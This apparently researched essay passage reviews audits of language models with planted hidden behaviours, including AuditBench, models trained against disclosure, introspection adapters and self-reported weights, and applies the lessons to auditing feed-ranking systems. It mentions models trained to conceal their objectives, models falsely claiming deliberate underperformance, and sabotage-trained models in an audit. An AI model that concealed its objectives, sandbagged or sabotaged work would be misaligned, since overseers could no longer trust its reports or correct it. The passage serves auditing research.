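The way researchers planted a behaviour affected auditors' success more than most of the tools did. Auditors who had models continue raw text found over 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, presumably because the models could reproduce parts of what they had read. When models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A feed's prediction models also learn from examples,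 records of what users clicked and liked, so the best results in *AuditBench* are probably a poor guide to how easily an auditor could find something hidden in such models.

The test's record of a model's planted behaviour can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 *AuditBench* models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their main models showed their behaviours more than the untrained model did, but that is a less demanding test. If a planted behaviour hardly ever appears, failing to find it does not necessarily mean the auditor did a bad job.

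### When nobody planted anything

Planting a behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to find than one that arose by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. They found, for example, that Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made it in only one of 30 answers.

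The researchers then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the user's message, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games did not improve its predictions. Their output often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

A tool's success in a game is clearly weak evidence that it will explain an ordinary model. The tools may still be useful on real systems, because the agent in this test could only read the network's activity, not alter it, and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden objective. Changing one thing and counting the results did work, and an auditor could test the reply weight in a feed the same way.

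### Asking a model for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted an objective much closer to a ranking formula. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 imaginary characters, such as "Macbeth" choosing between flats. Each option had five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every feature. The character chose the option with the higher weighted sum of features. During training, the models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

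The researchers then tried to recover the weights both by estimating them statistically from 50 new choices per character and by asking the model how heavily it was weighing each feature. The estimates from choices had a correlation of 0.84 with the planted weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models' own reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices.

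The accuracy of those reports was well above chance. Common sense does not explain this, because the same models without the training gave reports almost unrelated to the weights. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations between reported and actual weights for the other half rose to about 0.75. Even so, an auditor could not rely on such a report to check a claim like "a reply never counts more than ten times as much as a like", because a correlation of 0.75 leaves room for large errors in individual weights.

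Watching the choices worked well because the researchers knew all five features of every option and that the score was a simple sum. Someone watching a feed from outside doesn't know every feature of each item or how the score combines them.

A model can also follow its weights well and describe them badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same kind of test on an open model and compared two points in its training:

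| Correlation between | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and the model's choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The model's choices and its reports | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The researchers had not trained either version to report anything. An auditor who saw only the choices would have found the two models fairly similar, but one gave mostly useless reports and the other gave fairly accurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues could tell such models apart by looking inside the networks. In the accurate ones, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. But this check requires access to the network itself, and an auditor with that much access could usually just test the choices.

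None of these models had been trained to hide their weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been trained against disclosure, including the rebuilt model from the first game. They trained a small add-on on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that a new model would describe its own behaviours when the add-on was attached. Without the add-on, the rebuilt model's answers to 100 questions disclosed two of its 52 habits. With it, the answers disclosed 16, but never the objective behind them. A list of 16 habits is useful to an auditor but, like a list of a feed's effects, it doesn't show what the system optimises for.

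On *AuditBench*, an agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. The add-on also produced many false reports, often making models describe faults from its own training that they did not have. For example, in about 16% of answers, one group of models claimed to underperform on purpose, although nobody had trained them to. The adjustment towards "honest" answers in *AuditBench* had the same weakness, and agents wasted time on the false leads. Pressing a model harder to admit faults therefore produces more admissions, but some of them are false.

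### What carries over to feeds

A feed's configured objective should be easier to find than a language model's, provided the auditor has access to the platform's internal systems. A language model's objective may not be written down anywhere, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour or internal activity. A platform's engineers have to put ranking weights in a settings file before the system can use them, so an auditor who can read that file can look up the weight given to a reply without using a sparse autoencoder. The experts in the Trivago case could work with the actual weights.

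The prediction models are more like language models. If a model overestimates how many people will like a certain kind of post, the feed will favour that kind of post even though the formula doesn't mention it. Interpretability tools might help detect this, but comparing the predictions with what users later did would be simpler.

These games have no counterpart to the launch metric. A language model is a single file, and the auditors could examine it freely within their time limit. An auditor who excelled at every task in *AuditBench* could still miss the experiment reports that show why a platform kept one change to its feed and rejected another.

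The results on self-reports also apply only partly to recommender systems. An ordinary ranking system can't describe its own objective, so auditors ask the staff, who may know the weights exactly and still have a reason to describe them favourably. But some people now ask AI assistants to choose hotels or products for them. The tests apply directly to those recommendations, and suggest that an assistant's account of its own priorities deserves little trust until someone has compared it with the assistant's choices.

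### How auditors of feeds could be tested

A regulator or a university could give feed auditors a similar test. X's published code and small trained ranking model would be a good starting point. The organisers would set the weights themselves, so they would know the right answer. They would build, say, 20 feeds from the same posts and simulated users, and give auditors the same company statement for each: "A reply counts as much as five likes, and nothing else in the system favours one kind of post over another."

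For some of the feeds the statement would be true. The others would each break it, or obey it misleadingly, in a different way.

| What the organisers plant | What an auditor would need to find it |
|---|---|
| A reply counts as 20 likes | Enough pairs of posts whose order depends on a weight between 5 and 20 |
| Accounts more than a week old get different weights | Older accounts, or the settings file |
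| The like model overestimates likes on angry posts | Predictions to compare with actual likes |
| The statement is true, but managers kept only changes that increased time spent | Experiment reports, which the organisers would have to invent |

The organisers would assign teams at random to different kinds of access and give them all the same number of hours. Some teams would see only the feeds, some would also get the code, and others would get the live settings or the invented internal documents as well. Comparing their results would show how much each kind of access helps, which the DSA audits cannot show. Before starting, the organisers should check that each planted change alters the feeds, to avoid repeating the problem with the *AuditBench* models.

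The honest feeds are as important as the altered ones. Anthropic's blind test of its own audit included two harmless models as controls, alongside three trained to sabotage work. Suppose an auditor flags eight of ten altered feeds but also three of ten honest ones. If one in ten real platforms had a hidden objective, an audit of 100 platforms would on average flag eight that had one and 27 that didn't, so fewer than a quarter of the accusations would be right.

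Auditors should also be free to answer "cannot tell". This will sometimes be the correct answer for a team that sees only the output, for example when likes and replies rise and fall together in every post. The organisers could give one point for a right answer, take away three for a wrong one and give nothing for "cannot tell". An answer would then gain points on average only if the team was more than 75% sure of it. For the weights, teams could give ranges, and the organisers would reward narrow ranges that contained the true value. If the true value was 5, "between 3 and 6" would score higher than "between 0 and 1,000".

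Simulated users would not behave exactly like real ones, and auditors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary contract. A firm that did well would have shown that it could find a hidden objective, but it might still not report one at a company that was paying it. The regulator would therefore still need something like Gujarat's back-checks. It could also have a platform change the order of the posts in a few of the recorded feed requests given to its yearly auditor. The auditor would notice if it recomputed the scores, but not if it relied on managers' assurances.
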